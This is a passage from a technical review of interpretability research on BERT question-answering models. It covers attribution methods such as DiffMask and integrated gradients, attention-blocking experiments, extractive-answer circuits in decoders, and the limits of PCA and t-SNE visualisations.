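Removing a token is a more direct way to test whether a prediction depends on it. Erasure methods look for the smallest part of the input that still produces the same prediction. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, argue that these methods suffer from "hindsight bias". If the input contains only the answer span, a question-answering model will predict that span, so erasure discards everything else, including the question, even though the model needed the question to find the answer in the full text.

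They show the same problem in a model that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. Erasure keeps only a single 8, because that is enough to produce the answer "yes". But the model must have counted both digits, since it is right more than 99% of the time.

Their alternative, DiffMask, trains small classifiers to decide which tokens the model can do without, given only what its hidden states encode up to a certain layer:

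1. The model processes the full input.
2. At each layer up to the chosen one, a classifier votes to keep or drop each token. One vote is enough to drop it.
3. DiffMask replaces the dropped tokens' input vectors with a learned baseline vector b. If z_i is 1 for a kept token and 0 for a dropped one, the new input vector is z_i · x_i + (1 − z_i) · b.
4. The model processes the masked input, and DiffMask compares the new output probabilities with the original ones.

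DiffMask is trained to keep as few tokens as possible while limiting the change in the model's output. On SQuAD, the limit was a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 1, which is fairly loose. If the original model were certain of a span, the masked model could give that span a probability of only 0.37 and still meet the limit. In the upper layers, however, DiffMask masked over 95% of the tokens, and the model's prediction stayed the same in more than 90% of cases.

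DiffMask's classifiers have to work for every question in the dataset, so if the hidden states at layer 5 don't yet show which of two names is the answer, the classifiers have to keep both. This avoids hindsight bias. When De Cao and colleagues instead optimised a mask separately for each question, the result resembled that of erasure.

A second version of DiffMask replaces the hidden states of one layer and recomputes the layers above to test which hidden states the model still uses at that depth. De Cao and colleagues checked this version on the digit-counting model, which they had designed so that its first stage could not count. The correct attribution therefore gives equal weight to every 8 and every 1. DiffMask's average divergence from it was 0.00, compared with 0.27 for both integrated gradients and erasure.

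They then applied both versions to a 24-layer BERT-large model fine-tuned on SQuAD. In one example, the question is where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The context says they practised at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott, and gives similar details about the Panthers. DiffMask kept the question, the word for practising in both sentences and all the place names that could be the answer. It dropped the Santa Clara Marriott only after 13 to 16 layers.

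Across the validation set, DiffMask kept question tokens up to higher layers than context tokens, both as inputs and as hidden states. After layer 9, it could mask more than half of the hidden states, and the share rose steeply at layers 13 and 14. It kept the hidden states of the separator tokens at every layer except the last. Prepositions were unnecessary as inputs from almost the first layer, perhaps because BERT was pre-trained to fill in such words. Punctuation was usually needed until after layer 17.

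When the model answered wrongly, DiffMask still kept the tokens of the correct answer about 60% of the time. De Cao and colleagues take this to mean that the correct answer remained a candidate. The training limit supports this reading because it applies to all the output probabilities, not only the top answer's, and masking a strong second candidate would change them. But some wrong predictions include tokens of the correct answer, as "340M parameters" includes "340M". The paper also doesn't report how often DiffMask kept other names or numbers, so it is unclear how unusual 60% is.

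### The zero baseline

DiffMask learns its baseline because De Cao and colleagues doubt that a vector of zeros means "no information". They found no clear pattern in the integrated-gradients scores for their SQuAD example and suspect that the zero baseline was the main reason. Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended this baseline for text because training tends to give unimportant words vectors with small norms.

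That argument concerns word embeddings, whereas Ramnath and colleagues used zero vectors in place of hidden states at every layer. BERT normalises each hidden state before passing it on, so the layers above never received a vector near zero during training. Normalisation also cancels changes in a vector's length. If a layer did nothing else, halving its input would leave its output unchanged, and the whole difference in output between the baseline and the input would arise very close to zero. Fifty evenly spaced points between the two could miss it. Real layers do more than normalise, so the size of the error is unknown, and Ramnath and colleagues don't report whether their scores add up to the change in the output. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) identifies normalisation and attention as the main reasons gradient-based scores are unreliable in such models.

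*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) tested baselines on BERT classifiers for which the researchers knew the right attribution. They added artificial tokens that determined the label to the training data, then checked whether each method ranked these tokens highest. The figures below are for a single such token in short film reviews.

| Method | Correct token ranked first |
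|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 29% |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 29% |
| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | 71% |
| Length of the gradient vector | 99% |

Bastings and colleagues found that integrated gradients with a zero baseline did no better than a single gradient multiplied by the input, even with 1,000 points. They added up the coordinates of the integrated-gradients vector, whereas Ramnath and colleagues took its length, so these results don't transfer directly to Ramnath and colleagues' method. Taking the length greatly improved the plain gradient and might also improve integrated gradients.

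The mask token is a natural baseline for BERT's inputs because pre-training uses it to hide words. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, found that integrated gradients works better on BERT sentiment models with the mask token as the baseline than with the padding token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token as the baseline for a model trained to fill in masked text, and notes that models trained to continue text have no comparable baseline.

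BERT's training doesn't provide a baseline vector for the hidden states of, say, layer 7. The baseline can be learned instead, but it can then carry information itself. When De Cao and colleagues learned a baseline for a single sentence in a sentiment task, DiffMask could mask every hidden state at any layer, because the baseline had adapted to that sentence. Learning one baseline from the whole dataset makes this much harder.

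### Predicting the effect of changes to the text

If an attribution method correctly identifies what an answer depends on, its scores should help predict how changing the text affects the answer. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) tested this in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, using question-answering models based on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. In one HotpotQA example, the model correctly answered "yes" when asked whether two films were both documentaries. Integrated gradients and DiffMask both gave high scores to the word "documentary" in the context. But when Ye and colleagues replaced one or both occurrences with "romance", the model still answered "yes".

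They repeated this kind of test on 50 yes/no questions. On SQuAD, they used 276 questions with added sentences designed to mislead the model, and predicted whether it would keep its answer.

| Basis for the prediction | HotpotQA yes/no questions | SQuAD with misleading sentences |
|---|---|---|
| More common outcome | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| Model's confidence | 64.0% | 58.3% |
| DiffMask | 66.0% | 57.6% |
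| Integrated gradients | 72.0% | 61.6% |
| Layer-by-layer attribution to pairs of tokens | 84.0% | 70.0% |

These accuracies are somewhat optimistic because they use the best possible threshold on the scores. Ye and colleagues also had to choose which tokens' scores to add up, and a different rule might suit DiffMask better. DiffMask is designed to identify the tokens the model needs, not to rank them finely. Still, on SQuAD it predicted the model's behaviour no better than the model's confidence did. The most accurate method scores pairs of tokens, such as a question word and a context word, which suggests that scores for single tokens miss part of how these models relate a question to its context.

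### Attribution and the cluster plots

In both the attribution studies and the cluster plots, the answer stands out in the upper layers, though we would expect this anyway from the span head and the residual connections. In both, other candidates can stand out with it. Van Aken and colleagues noted this in some plots, "four" is an example in Ramnath and colleagues' study, and De Cao and colleagues found that correct answers often remain necessary when the model predicts something else. Such candidates are not always visible in the plots. In the "lectures" example, the sentence with the correct answer did not stand out.

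According to van Aken and colleagues, BERT-large joins the question and the supporting facts in layers 13 to 18 of 24. By then, DiffMask can replace more than half of the hidden states with little effect on the output. Van Aken and colleagues' plots show every token as a point, so many points in their clusters may represent hidden states that the model no longer needs. The separator tokens have no role in their four-phase account, but DiffMask keeps these tokens' hidden states almost to the top layer. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the separators mark where the question and the context end. Their hidden states may also contain large constants like those in GPT-2's first token. DiffMask uses the same baseline vector for all tokens in a layer, so it would have to keep such hidden states even if they contained no information about the text.

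The studies differ most from the plots on the role of the question. On SQuAD, the question words that recur in the context are most important in the first three layers, and their share falls to 14.7% by layer 5 (counting from 0) of Ramnath and colleagues' 12-layer model. Much of the information from these words may therefore have reached other tokens before the third quarter of the layers, where the plots show the question joining the supporting facts. According to DiffMask, the question's own tokens remain necessary into later layers than most of the context, even though the plots show them moving away from the answer. Hidden states can therefore lie far from the answer and still contribute to it. Blocking attention between the question and the context at chosen layers can test when they do.

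## How question information reaches the context

According to the four-phase account, the question's tokens cluster with those of the supporting facts in the third quarter of BERT's layers. This implies that the model sorts the context by relevance to the question before it selects an answer. To do so, it must already have passed information about the question to the context tokens through self-attention. Researchers have tested when this happens by pairing one context with several questions and by blocking attention between the question and the context.

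### One context, several questions

In *DeFormer*, Cao, Trivedi and colleagues (2020) gave a BERT question-answering model 100 SQuAD paragraphs, each with five different questions. This produced five versions of each paragraph's representation at every layer. They measured the average cosine distance of the five versions from their mean, averaged it over the paragraphs and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. This variation was low in the lower layers and high in the upper ones.

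Because of the rescaling, this shows only how the layers compare, not how strongly the context depends on the question at any of them. Some of the variation comes from question length, because the question comes first in the input and a longer one moves every context token to a later position, changing its position embedding. In the top layers, some should also come from the answer tokens, which usually differ between questions and should stand out by the loss argument. The measure also gives one number for the whole paragraph, so it can't show whether the relevant sentence changes more than the others, as it should under the four-phase account.

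*Block-Skim* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2021) looked for signs of relevance in the attention weights of a BERT-base model fine-tuned on SQuAD. At layer 4 of 12, the weights of the correct answer's tokens looked the same as those of irrelevant tokens. At layer 9, the answer tokens' weights were clearly larger. A small network trained on one layer's attention weights to predict whether a block of text contained the answer also did better with higher layers.

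Guan and colleagues then trained BERT together with such a network at each layer, so that the model could drop irrelevant blocks of 32 tokens as it processed the text layer by layer. This model needed about a third of the computation and scored an F1 of 88.5, compared with 88.3 for ordinary BERT. When they left the fine-tuned BERT unchanged and trained only the networks, the networks were less accurate, especially at layer 6. Joint training therefore made relevance easier to detect in the middle layers than in ordinary BERT.

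### Keeping the question and the context apart

Cao and colleagues wanted to process a context once and reuse the result for any question. Their model, DeFormer, runs the question and the context separately through the first nine of BERT-base's 12 layers and lets them attend to each other only in the last three. It starts from BERT's pre-trained weights. During fine-tuning, two extra loss terms penalize differences from an ordinary fine-tuned model's output probabilities and upper-layer hidden states.

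DeFormer scored an F1 of 87.1 on SQuAD, 1.4 points below the ordinary model's 88.5. Without the additional loss terms, it scored 85.8. A model can therefore answer most SQuAD questions even if the context's hidden states contain no information about the question until the tenth layer. The task doesn't require the model to sort the context by relevance in the third quarter of its layers.

This doesn't show what ordinary BERT does. Fine-tuning adjusts all of DeFormer's weights, so its last three layers can learn to do what the ordinary model does in layer 5 or layer 8. Cao and colleagues found that the two models' hidden states were similar in the lower layers but differed significantly in the upper ones, which gives some support to this possibility. The number of separated layers matters too. Without the additional loss terms, separating the first three layers of BERT-base, or the first 13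 of BERT-large's 24, barely reduced performance. As more layers were separated, performance fell slowly at first and steeply only near the output.

Two studies of ranking models show that retraining a model without some of its attention can give a misleading picture of whether the original model uses that attention. These relatives of BERT receive a search query and a document, and predict from the CLS token how relevant the document is. In *Investigating the Effects of Sparse Attention on Cross-Encoders*, Schlatt, Fröbe and Hagen (2023) fine-tuned a six-layer model in which the query's tokens could not attend to the document. Its ranking quality on short passages was 0.615 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost the same as the 0.619 of a model with full attention. This does not prove that models with full attention make no use of attention from the query to the document, because the restricted model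 was fine-tuned to work without it.

A retrained model can do without this route, but Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) found in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* that an unmodified 12-layer model of the same family relies on it. They copied the outputs of individual attention heads between runs on slightly different documents and traced the effects. In layers 0 to 8 (counting from 0), 13 heads let the query's tokens collect information about matching words in the document. Four heads in layer 10 then pass this information to the CLS token. When they replaced the outputs of the 13 heads with their averages, the mean score of documents containing an extra query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4.

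DeFormer could also be used to test the cluster plots, though Cao and colleagues didn't do this. The question and the context can't influence each other up to DeFormer's eighth layer, so if the question's tokens still lay near the supporting fact in a plot of that layer, shared words would probably explain the cluster. Plotting the same context with an unrelated question would be a similar check on ordinary BERT.

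### Four attention zones

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Multilingual Multi-Aspect Explainability Analyses on Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, blocked attention in BERT-base directly. They divided it into four zones according to which tokens attend and which tokens they attend to, using Q for the question and P for the passage (the context). In the P2Q zone, context tokens attend to question tokens, so information flows from the question to the context, opposite to the direction the label suggests. The paper once reverses this by describing Q2P as question information flowing to the passage.

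Setting a zone's attention scores to −10,000 before the softmax blocks the zone by reducing its attention weights to practically zero. The block was in place either throughout fine-tuning or only afterwards, in a model fine-tuned with full attention. The table shows the exact-match score on SQuAD when a zone is blocked in every layer. With nothing blocked, the score is 80.7.

| Blocked attention | Label | Blocked during fine-tuning | Blocked in the finished model |
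|---|---|---|---|
| From context to question | P2Q | 12.8 | 4.4 |
| From context to context | P² | 34.4 | 6.9 |
| From question to question | Q² | 76.4 | 40.5 |
| From question to context | Q2P | 79.9 | 77.5 |

On the Chinese dataset CMRC 2018, blocking context-to-question attention during fine-tuning also reduced exact match from 63.8 to 15.1, while blocking question-to-context attention had no harmful effect.

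Cui and colleagues suggest that context-to-question attention matters more because the context is longer, so blocking it affects more tokens. A simpler explanation is that the span head scores each context token using only that token's hidden state. If the context tokens can't attend to the question, the model can hardly give different answers to different questions about the same paragraph. The 12.8% it still gets right are probably mostly answers that one could guess without the question. In the ranking model, where the output comes from the CLS token, question-to-context attention was important instead.

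The more informative result is that the finished model loses only 3.2 points when question-to-context attention is blocked, even though the question's hidden states can then hardly depend on the context. So if the question tokens cluster with the supporting fact in the plots because they take in information from the context, the model barely needs that step. The plots would look much the same if the context tokens had instead become more like the question, and the model does need information to flow from the question to the context.

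A model fine-tuned with attention within the question comes to depend on it, although the task hardly requires it. Blocking this attention after fine-tuning cuts the score to 40.5, but a model fine-tuned without it reaches 76.4.

### Blocking one layer at a time

In a follow-up, *Visualizing attention zones in machine reading comprehension models*, Cui, Zhang and Liu (2022) block a zone in a single layer of the trained BERT-base model and measure exact match on SQuAD. The table shows the results for five of the 12 layers, numbered from 1, averaged over five training runs.

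| Blocked layer | Context to question | Context to context | All attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.8 | 66.3 | 78.4 |
| 5 | 77.9 | 79.7 | 77.4 |
| 9 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| 11 | 72.2 | 78.5 | 76.8 |
| 12 | 80.9 | 78.9 | 80.8 |

Blocking context-to-question attention in a single layer lowers performance by more than one point only in layers 5, 9 and 11. The losses from blocking each of the 12 layers separately add up to about 13 points, whereas blocking them all at once lowers performance by 76. The layers must therefore be able to compensate for one another: if context tokens can't get information from the question in layer 7, they can get it in another layer. The model could therefore still normally combine question and context in layers 7 and 8, even though blocking either one shows no effect. Blocking the first six or nine layers together in a finished model would be a better test,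 but Cui and colleagues don't report one.

Layer 11 is the hardest to replace, although the size of its effect is uncertain. In one additional training run, exact match fell to 76.4 rather than 72.2. An important late layer would fit the DiffMask results for BERT-large, in which the question's hidden states remained necessary until later layers than most of the context's. If context tokens still use information from the question just below the top layer, the model has to preserve that information until then.

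The last column of the table shows a problem with the method. Blocking all attention in layer 1 hurts performance much less than blocking only the attention within the context. This happens because of the softmax. If every score in a row is −10,000, the softmax gives all tokens the same weight, so each token receives a plain average of the whole input. If only the scores for the context are −10,000, context tokens attend only to the question and the special tokens, which gives the higher layers a mixture they never received during training. Cui and colleagues conclude from the drop to 66.3 that the model begins to understand the passage in the first layer, but much of the drop may instead come from this unfamiliar mixture. The same applies to layer 11, where blocking all attention also hurts performance less than blocking only one zone.

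Blocking context-to-question attention in layer 12, the top layer, has no harmful effect, and neither does blocking all attention in that layer. The context tokens must therefore already contain the information the span head needs when they enter layer 12. This fits the VisBERT example in which the predicted answer was separate from the other tokens at layer 10.

An attention pattern is weak evidence of how the model reaches its answer. Cui and colleagues plotted attention for the question "Where is the pen?" and a context with a book on the desk and a pen on the chair. In layer 12, "on the chair" attended to "where", and "where" attended to both "on the desk" and "on the chair". They infer that the model combines attention in both directions to reach its answer. But their blocking results show that it can usually answer without any selective attention in that layer. They note that layer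 11 has a similar pattern, which may be the one that matters.

**ELECTRA and ALBERT.** Cui and colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer test with two relatives of BERT. ELECTRA is pre-trained to detect replaced words, and ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer. In BERT and ELECTRA, attention within the context had the largest effect, followed by context-to-question attention. In ALBERT, attention within the context also had the largest effect, but the other three zones mattered about equally. They attribute this to the shared weights, which prevent a layer from specialising. The larger versions of all three models were less affected when a single layer was blocked, probably because they have more layers that can compensate. It is uncertain whether attention within the context really matters most, because blocking it creates the unusual mixture described above.

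The results are compatible with the attribution scores that led Ramnath and colleagues to conclude that question and context interact in BERT's first layers. Those scores show that the answer depends on context words that also occur in the question, but they don't show that information from the question has already reached those words. The same words should matter in DeFormer's first layer, because its top layers need them to find the answer, even though no information passes between question and context until layer 10.

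### Models that process text from left to right

Most current language models are decoders like GPT-2, in which each token attends only to earlier tokens. If the context comes before the question, the question can't affect the context's hidden states at any layer. The model therefore can't sort the context tokens by relevance to the question in advance, and has to pick out the relevant part when later tokens attend to the context.

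The order of the prompt should therefore matter. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 decoders with up to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about a text. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the text came first and 54.5% when it came after the question and the options. When the text comes last, the options' hidden states can't depend on it. Replacing those states in the middle and upper layers with the ones from the text-first prompt raised accuracy by 6 points, and repeating the options after the text raised it by 8.

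For BERT and two similar models, the order made a difference of only 0.02 points. Attention in both directions would explain this, but these models answered by filling in a masked token, and a gap near zero could also mean they were mostly guessing.

Ok and Lee also put the text first and blocked the options from attending to it. Accuracy fell to 42.5%, compared with 54.5% when the text came last, where the options can't attend to it either. With the text last, its tokens can attend to the options, which may help. The rest of the difference is probably damage from the blocking itself, as in BERT.

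### Circuits for extractive answering

In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) searched for the circuit (the set of components and connections responsible for a behaviour) that carries an answer from the context to the output. They studied Vicuna-7B, Phi-3 and Llama-3-8B, and later Llama-3-70B, with prompts that put the context before the question.

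A decoder can also answer from what it learned in training. To tell when a model used the context, they took 1,000 factual questions from an existing dataset, had Llama-3-70B write a context for each and then replaced the answer in it. For "Where is Vinson Massif located?", the context places the mountain in Africa instead of Antarctica. A model that answers "Africa" must have used the context. In a second version, a dash replaces the answer, and the model has to rely on its memory. They then used a method called path patching:

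1. Run the model on the prompt, and again on a corrupted prompt with a different subject and answer.
2. Take the output of one component, such as an attention head, at the last token of the corrupted prompt and copy it into the original run.
3. Hold all other components at their original outputs, so that only the copied component's direct effect on the next word remains.
4. Score the component as 1 minus the probability of the original answer. Combine the highest-scoring components until the joint score is high enough.

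For answers from the context, four or five attention layers, or about ten heads, were enough for a score above 0.95. Answers from memory involved more than 15 attention layers or 30 heads, and depended more on the feed-forward networks. In Llama-3-8B, all 14 heads listed for the context circuit are in the upper half of its 32 layers. The lower layers may still matter, because the method measures direct effects on the output at the last token, which favours late components and leaves out the earlier steps that determine where these heads attend. Basu and colleagues also searched for components that feed into the circuit, but left a detailed study of them to later work.

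Removing the circuit cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 84% to 12% on NQ-Swap, a dataset whose contexts contain a substitute for the real answer. Removing randomly chosen components lowered accuracy less. The circuit came from a different set of questions, so this is good evidence that the model uses these heads generally when it copies an answer from a text.

The researchers also took the questions that the models had answered from memory and increased the attention to the answer's position in the context. The models then gave the context's answer in 92% of cases, compared with 68% when the researchers instead disabled the feed-forward networks of the memory circuit. Since the context's "answer" was a dash, the experiment shows that these heads copy whatever they attend to strongly, but it doesn't explain how they find the right place.

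One head in each model attends mainly to the answer's words in the context, even when the model answers from memory. In these cases, the model therefore encodes the location of the context's answer but doesn't use it. Basu and colleagues used this head to find the source of an answer, and adding the passages it found to the prompt improved accuracy by up to 9%.

The tool worked less well when an answer depended on several parts of the text. For comparison questions the model answered with only "yes" or "no", the passages the tool selected matched the marked evidence with an F1 of 0.14. When the model also wrote out supporting words from the context, F1 rose to 0.48. The head seems to locate the words the model is copying, which are not necessarily the facts the answer depends on.

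## Whether a two-dimensional picture shows real clusters

The four-phase account starts from plots that reduce each token's 768 coordinates to two. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review of such methods, recommends using plots to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses in other ways. How much a plot establishes on its own depends on how the method places the points, which PCA and t-SNE do very differently.

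### Gaps and overlaps in a PCA plot

A PCA plot keeps the two axes along which the tokens vary most and drops the rest. Because all the axes are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives

(full distance)² = (distance in the plot)² + (distance along the dropped axes)²

The distance between two tokens in the plot therefore can't exceed their distance in the full space. If every answer token is at least 10 units from every context token in the plot, the same is true in the full space. This guarantee fails if the software also rescales the axes. Two tokens that overlap in the plot may still be far apart along the dropped axes.

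A gap is not yet a cluster, however. The tokens of a cluster must lie closer to one another than to other tokens, and the dropped axes can put the answer tokens almost as far from each other as from the context. The silhouette score measures this. For token i, let a_i be its average distance to the other tokens in its group and b_i its average distance to the tokens of the nearest other group. Then

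s_i = (b_i − a_i) / max(a_i, b_i)

The score is close to 1 for a token in a tight group far from the other group, 0 for a token equally far from both groups, and negative for a token closer to the other group. A token that is alone in its group gets 0 by definition, so the score doesn't measure how well a one-token answer such as "detention" is separated from the other tokens.

The example below has three context tokens and two answer tokens on a line. In the last column, each token also has a value of 14.1 on an axis of its own, where the other tokens have 0. This adds 400 to the squared distance between any two tokens.

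| Token | Position | a | b | Score | Score with the extra axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 0 | 3 | 11 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Context | 2 | 2 | 9 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Context | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Answer | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Answer | 12 | 2 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The extra axes reduce the average score from 0.73 to 0.08, so the two groups are barely separated. Yet the first axis of a PCA plot would still show the five tokens in the same arrangement, only 1.7 times as wide. A gap in the plot therefore shows that the answer differs from the context in the plotted directions, but not that the answer tokens are similar overall. A silhouette score computed from all 768 coordinates would help show whether they are, but van Aken and colleagues don't report one.

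### When PCA shows the answer

PCA ranks directions by variance, which depends on the size of a group as well as its distance from the other tokens. If a share p of the tokens lies d units from the rest along some direction, this adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance there. For 2 answer tokens among 150, at a distance of 30, that is

(2/150) × (148/150) × 900 ≈ 11.8

If no other direction has a variance above 11.8, the answer's direction becomes the first component and the two tokens stand alone at one side of the plot. If one unrelated direction has more, the answer appears along the second axis. If two have more, the answer is hidden: its tokens may appear in the middle of the context although they are at least 30 units from all of it. Larger groups need much less distance to reach the same variance:

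| Group | Tokens (of 150) | Distance that adds 11.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 2 | 30 |
| Full stops | 5 | 19.2 |
| Question | 12 | 12.7 |
| One sentence | 30 | 8.6 |
| Half of the text | 75 | 6.9 |

A distance of 30 is a high estimate. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that most of the CLS token's final hidden states in BERT-base without fine-tuning have a length of about 14, and two vectors of that length are at most 28 apart. At a distance of 15, the two answer tokens would add only 3.0. The loss may require even less. If w_s has length 1, the gap of 7.2 needed for a start probability of 0.9 in the earlier example would add 0.34. A model can therefore predict an answer confidently even if the plot shows no separation.

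PCA is also more likely to show the longer answers of SubjQA than the short ones of SQuAD, even if the model separates both equally well, because longer answers add more variance. At a distance of 30, a one-token answer adds 6.0 and a seven-token answer adds 40.0. A longer context makes the answer harder to see.

Fitting PCA separately to each layer can also make a token appear to move when it hasn't. Suppose the answer lies 30 units from the context at both layer 8 and layer 11. At layer 8, two other directions have variances of 20 and 14, both larger than the variance along the direction separating the answer from the context, so a two-dimensional plot leaves that direction out. By layer 11, those variances have shrunk to 10 and 9, and the separating direction becomes the first component. The plots would show the answer moving away from the context in the last phase, although only the other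 tokens have changed. Plotting every layer along one fixed direction, such as w_s, would avoid this.

Van Aken and colleagues don't give the share of the total variance that their plot displays, which would help readers judge how much it leaves out. *How does BERT capture semantics?* (Yenicelik, Schmidt and Kilcher, 2020) reports that the first ten components of BERT's vectors for a single word in many sentences accounted for 30% of the variance, so the first two accounted for less. The tokens of one question and its context may vary differently, but a plot of them could easily leave out most of the variation.

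### How t-SNE exaggerates and hides groups

The t-SNE method first converts the distances d_ij from each token i into shares that add up to 1:

p_j|i = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

It adjusts σ_i for each token so that every token has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, which the user sets with a parameter called perplexity. It then moves the points on the plane until shares calculated in a similar way from the distances there match the original shares as closely as possible.

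Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies each term in the fraction by exp(−C / 2σ_i²), and this factor cancels. The five tokens in the silhouette example therefore have exactly the same t-SNE plots with and without the extra axes. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this property to prove that a plot with perfectly separate clusters can come from data whose silhouette score is arbitrarily close to zero. They also took 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the distances by about 1%. Different changes produced completely different plots.

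t-SNE can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE displayed both clusters. When they added one point at the overall mean, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed. They repeated the test on RoBERTa vectors for 2,225 BBC news articles, and adding 220 such points halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot.

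A result from Bergam and colleagues matters more for the last of the four phases. They prove that no t-SNE plot can show a point as extremely far from all the others, whatever the data, and in their tests t-SNE often placed distant points inside the main groups. PCA preserved such outliers much better. An answer like "detention" that lies far from everything else is an outlier, which may be one reason why van Aken and colleagues found PCA's clusters the most distinct. But a few outliers can dominate a PCA plot and squeeze everything else together, as GPT-2's first token did.

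t-SNE can still show real clusters. Earlier proofs show that sufficiently well-separated, round clusters appear as clusters in its plots, and Bergam and colleagues note that ignoring a constant in the distances may help to filter out noise. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) cites research that recommends t-SNE for finding clusters and advises against PCA. It also found that researchers commonly interpret the distance between two clusters in a t-SNE plot, which the method doesn't preserve. Ramnath and colleagues' plots, in which "four" stays next to "eight", are safer to interpret because they concern near neighbours, but they show only that the two numbers are close compared with other tokens. The actual distance could be large.

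Repeating the projection is a limited check. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters in t-SNE plots change from run to run on some datasets, while on others the plots are very stable even though they fit noise. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) shows that in many cases no method can keep neighbours close and other points far apart in a fixed, small number of dimensions, so some distortion is unavoidable.

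Muttenthaler and colleagues compared PCA and t-SNE plots, but agreement between the two doesn't show how distinct the groups are in the full space. This is because neither plot reveals whether the same large amount has been added to every squared distance.

### Separability without clusters

One might try to avoid plots by checking whether a plane in the full space divides the answer tokens from the context. For a single text, this check always succeeds. Give each of the 150 tokens a label y_i of +1 or −1 and look for a plane with

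w · h_i + b = y_i

for every token. These are 150 equations with 769 unknowns, the 768 coordinates of w and the number b. They have a solution for any choice of labels if the points are in general position, which here means that no token lies in the flat space through some of the others. There are about 10⁴⁵ ways to label 150 tokens, and a plane exists for every one of them, including labels assigned by coin toss. The answer is therefore as separable at layer 1 as at layer 11. The test becomes informative only if one plane works for texts that played no part in choosing it, as the span head's fixed vectors do.

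On a two-dimensional plot, a straight line can produce only 22,352 of those labellings. PCA also chooses its axes without using the labels. So when the answer tokens are separate from the other tokens in a PCA plot, this is a real observation about that text, and much stronger evidence than a plane that separates them in 768 dimensions.

Yenicelik and colleagues dealt with the problem by reducing the vectors with PCA before training a linear classifier to tell a word's two most common senses apart. The vectors came from the last layer of BERT without fine-tuning. On examples it had not seen, the classifier's accuracy, averaged over the words "was", "one" and "is", was 74% with 10 components and 89% with 100, compared with about 50% for guessing, so the senses occupy different regions.

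They then looked for clusters, using algorithms that determine the number of clusters automatically. With default settings, none found any distinct clusters. With tuned settings, the best algorithm's agreement with the dictionary senses was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. This is below the 0.7 they regard as the minimum for a significant overlap. The regions were separable but had no gaps between them.

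K-means could not have shown this, because the number of groups is set before it runs. Choosing the k with the highest silhouette score would be less subjective than taking k from the plot, but the score is defined only for two or more groups, so it can't directly show that one group describes the data best. Testing that would require comparing the highest score with scores from data that has the same overall spread but no clusters.

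### The narrow cone and the outlier dimensions

The hidden states of BERT and GPT-2 occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading evenly in all directions. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of randomly chosen words from different sentences, which would be 0 if the directions were uniform. It was above 0 in every layer of both models and generally higher in the upper layers. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer.

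A cosine similarity is hard to interpret without this baseline. In a layer where random words have a similarity of 0.99, a pair with 0.95 is unusually dissimilar. Ethayarajh subtracts each layer's baseline before comparing layers. After this adjustment, words from the same sentence become less similar in BERT's upper layers, but generally remain more similar than random words. PCA subtracts the mean of the vectors, so the cone affects PCA plots less, and probably Muttenthaler and colleagues' cosines too.

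Much of the cone comes from a few coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, broke down the cosine similarity of 500,000 random token pairs into the contributions of the 768 coordinates. In layer 11 of BERT-base (counting the embeddings as layer 0), a single coordinate supplied 88% of the average similarity. When they removed it, the new similarities explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones. That one coordinate therefore almost entirely determines which tokens count as similar in that layer. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance, which k-means and the silhouette score normally use.

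These coordinates affect the model's predictions much less than they affect the similarities. Timkey and van Schijndel found this by setting one coordinate at a time to zero and measuring how far BERT's predictions of hidden words changed. The difference between the two effects was smaller in BERT's last layer than in GPT-2's. The values of the coordinates that dominated the similarities were especially sensitive to full stops and to the first position in the input.

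An outlier coordinate with a large variance can become an axis of a PCA plot by itself. In the 150-token example, five full stops that lie 20 units from the other tokens add 12.9 to the variance, more than the two answer tokens add at 30 units. The most prominent gap would separate punctuation from words. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardizing the vectors by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Standardizing brought the similarities between vectors closer to people's judgements of word similarity in almost all layers, except the early layers of BERT. After standardization, PCA's guarantee about gaps applies to the rescaled distances instead of the original ones.

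Timkey and van Schijndel studied BERT without fine-tuning, so their results may not carry over to a question-answering model. Van Aken and colleagues could check this by repeating their plots with standardized hidden states.

### Patterns in arbitrary directions

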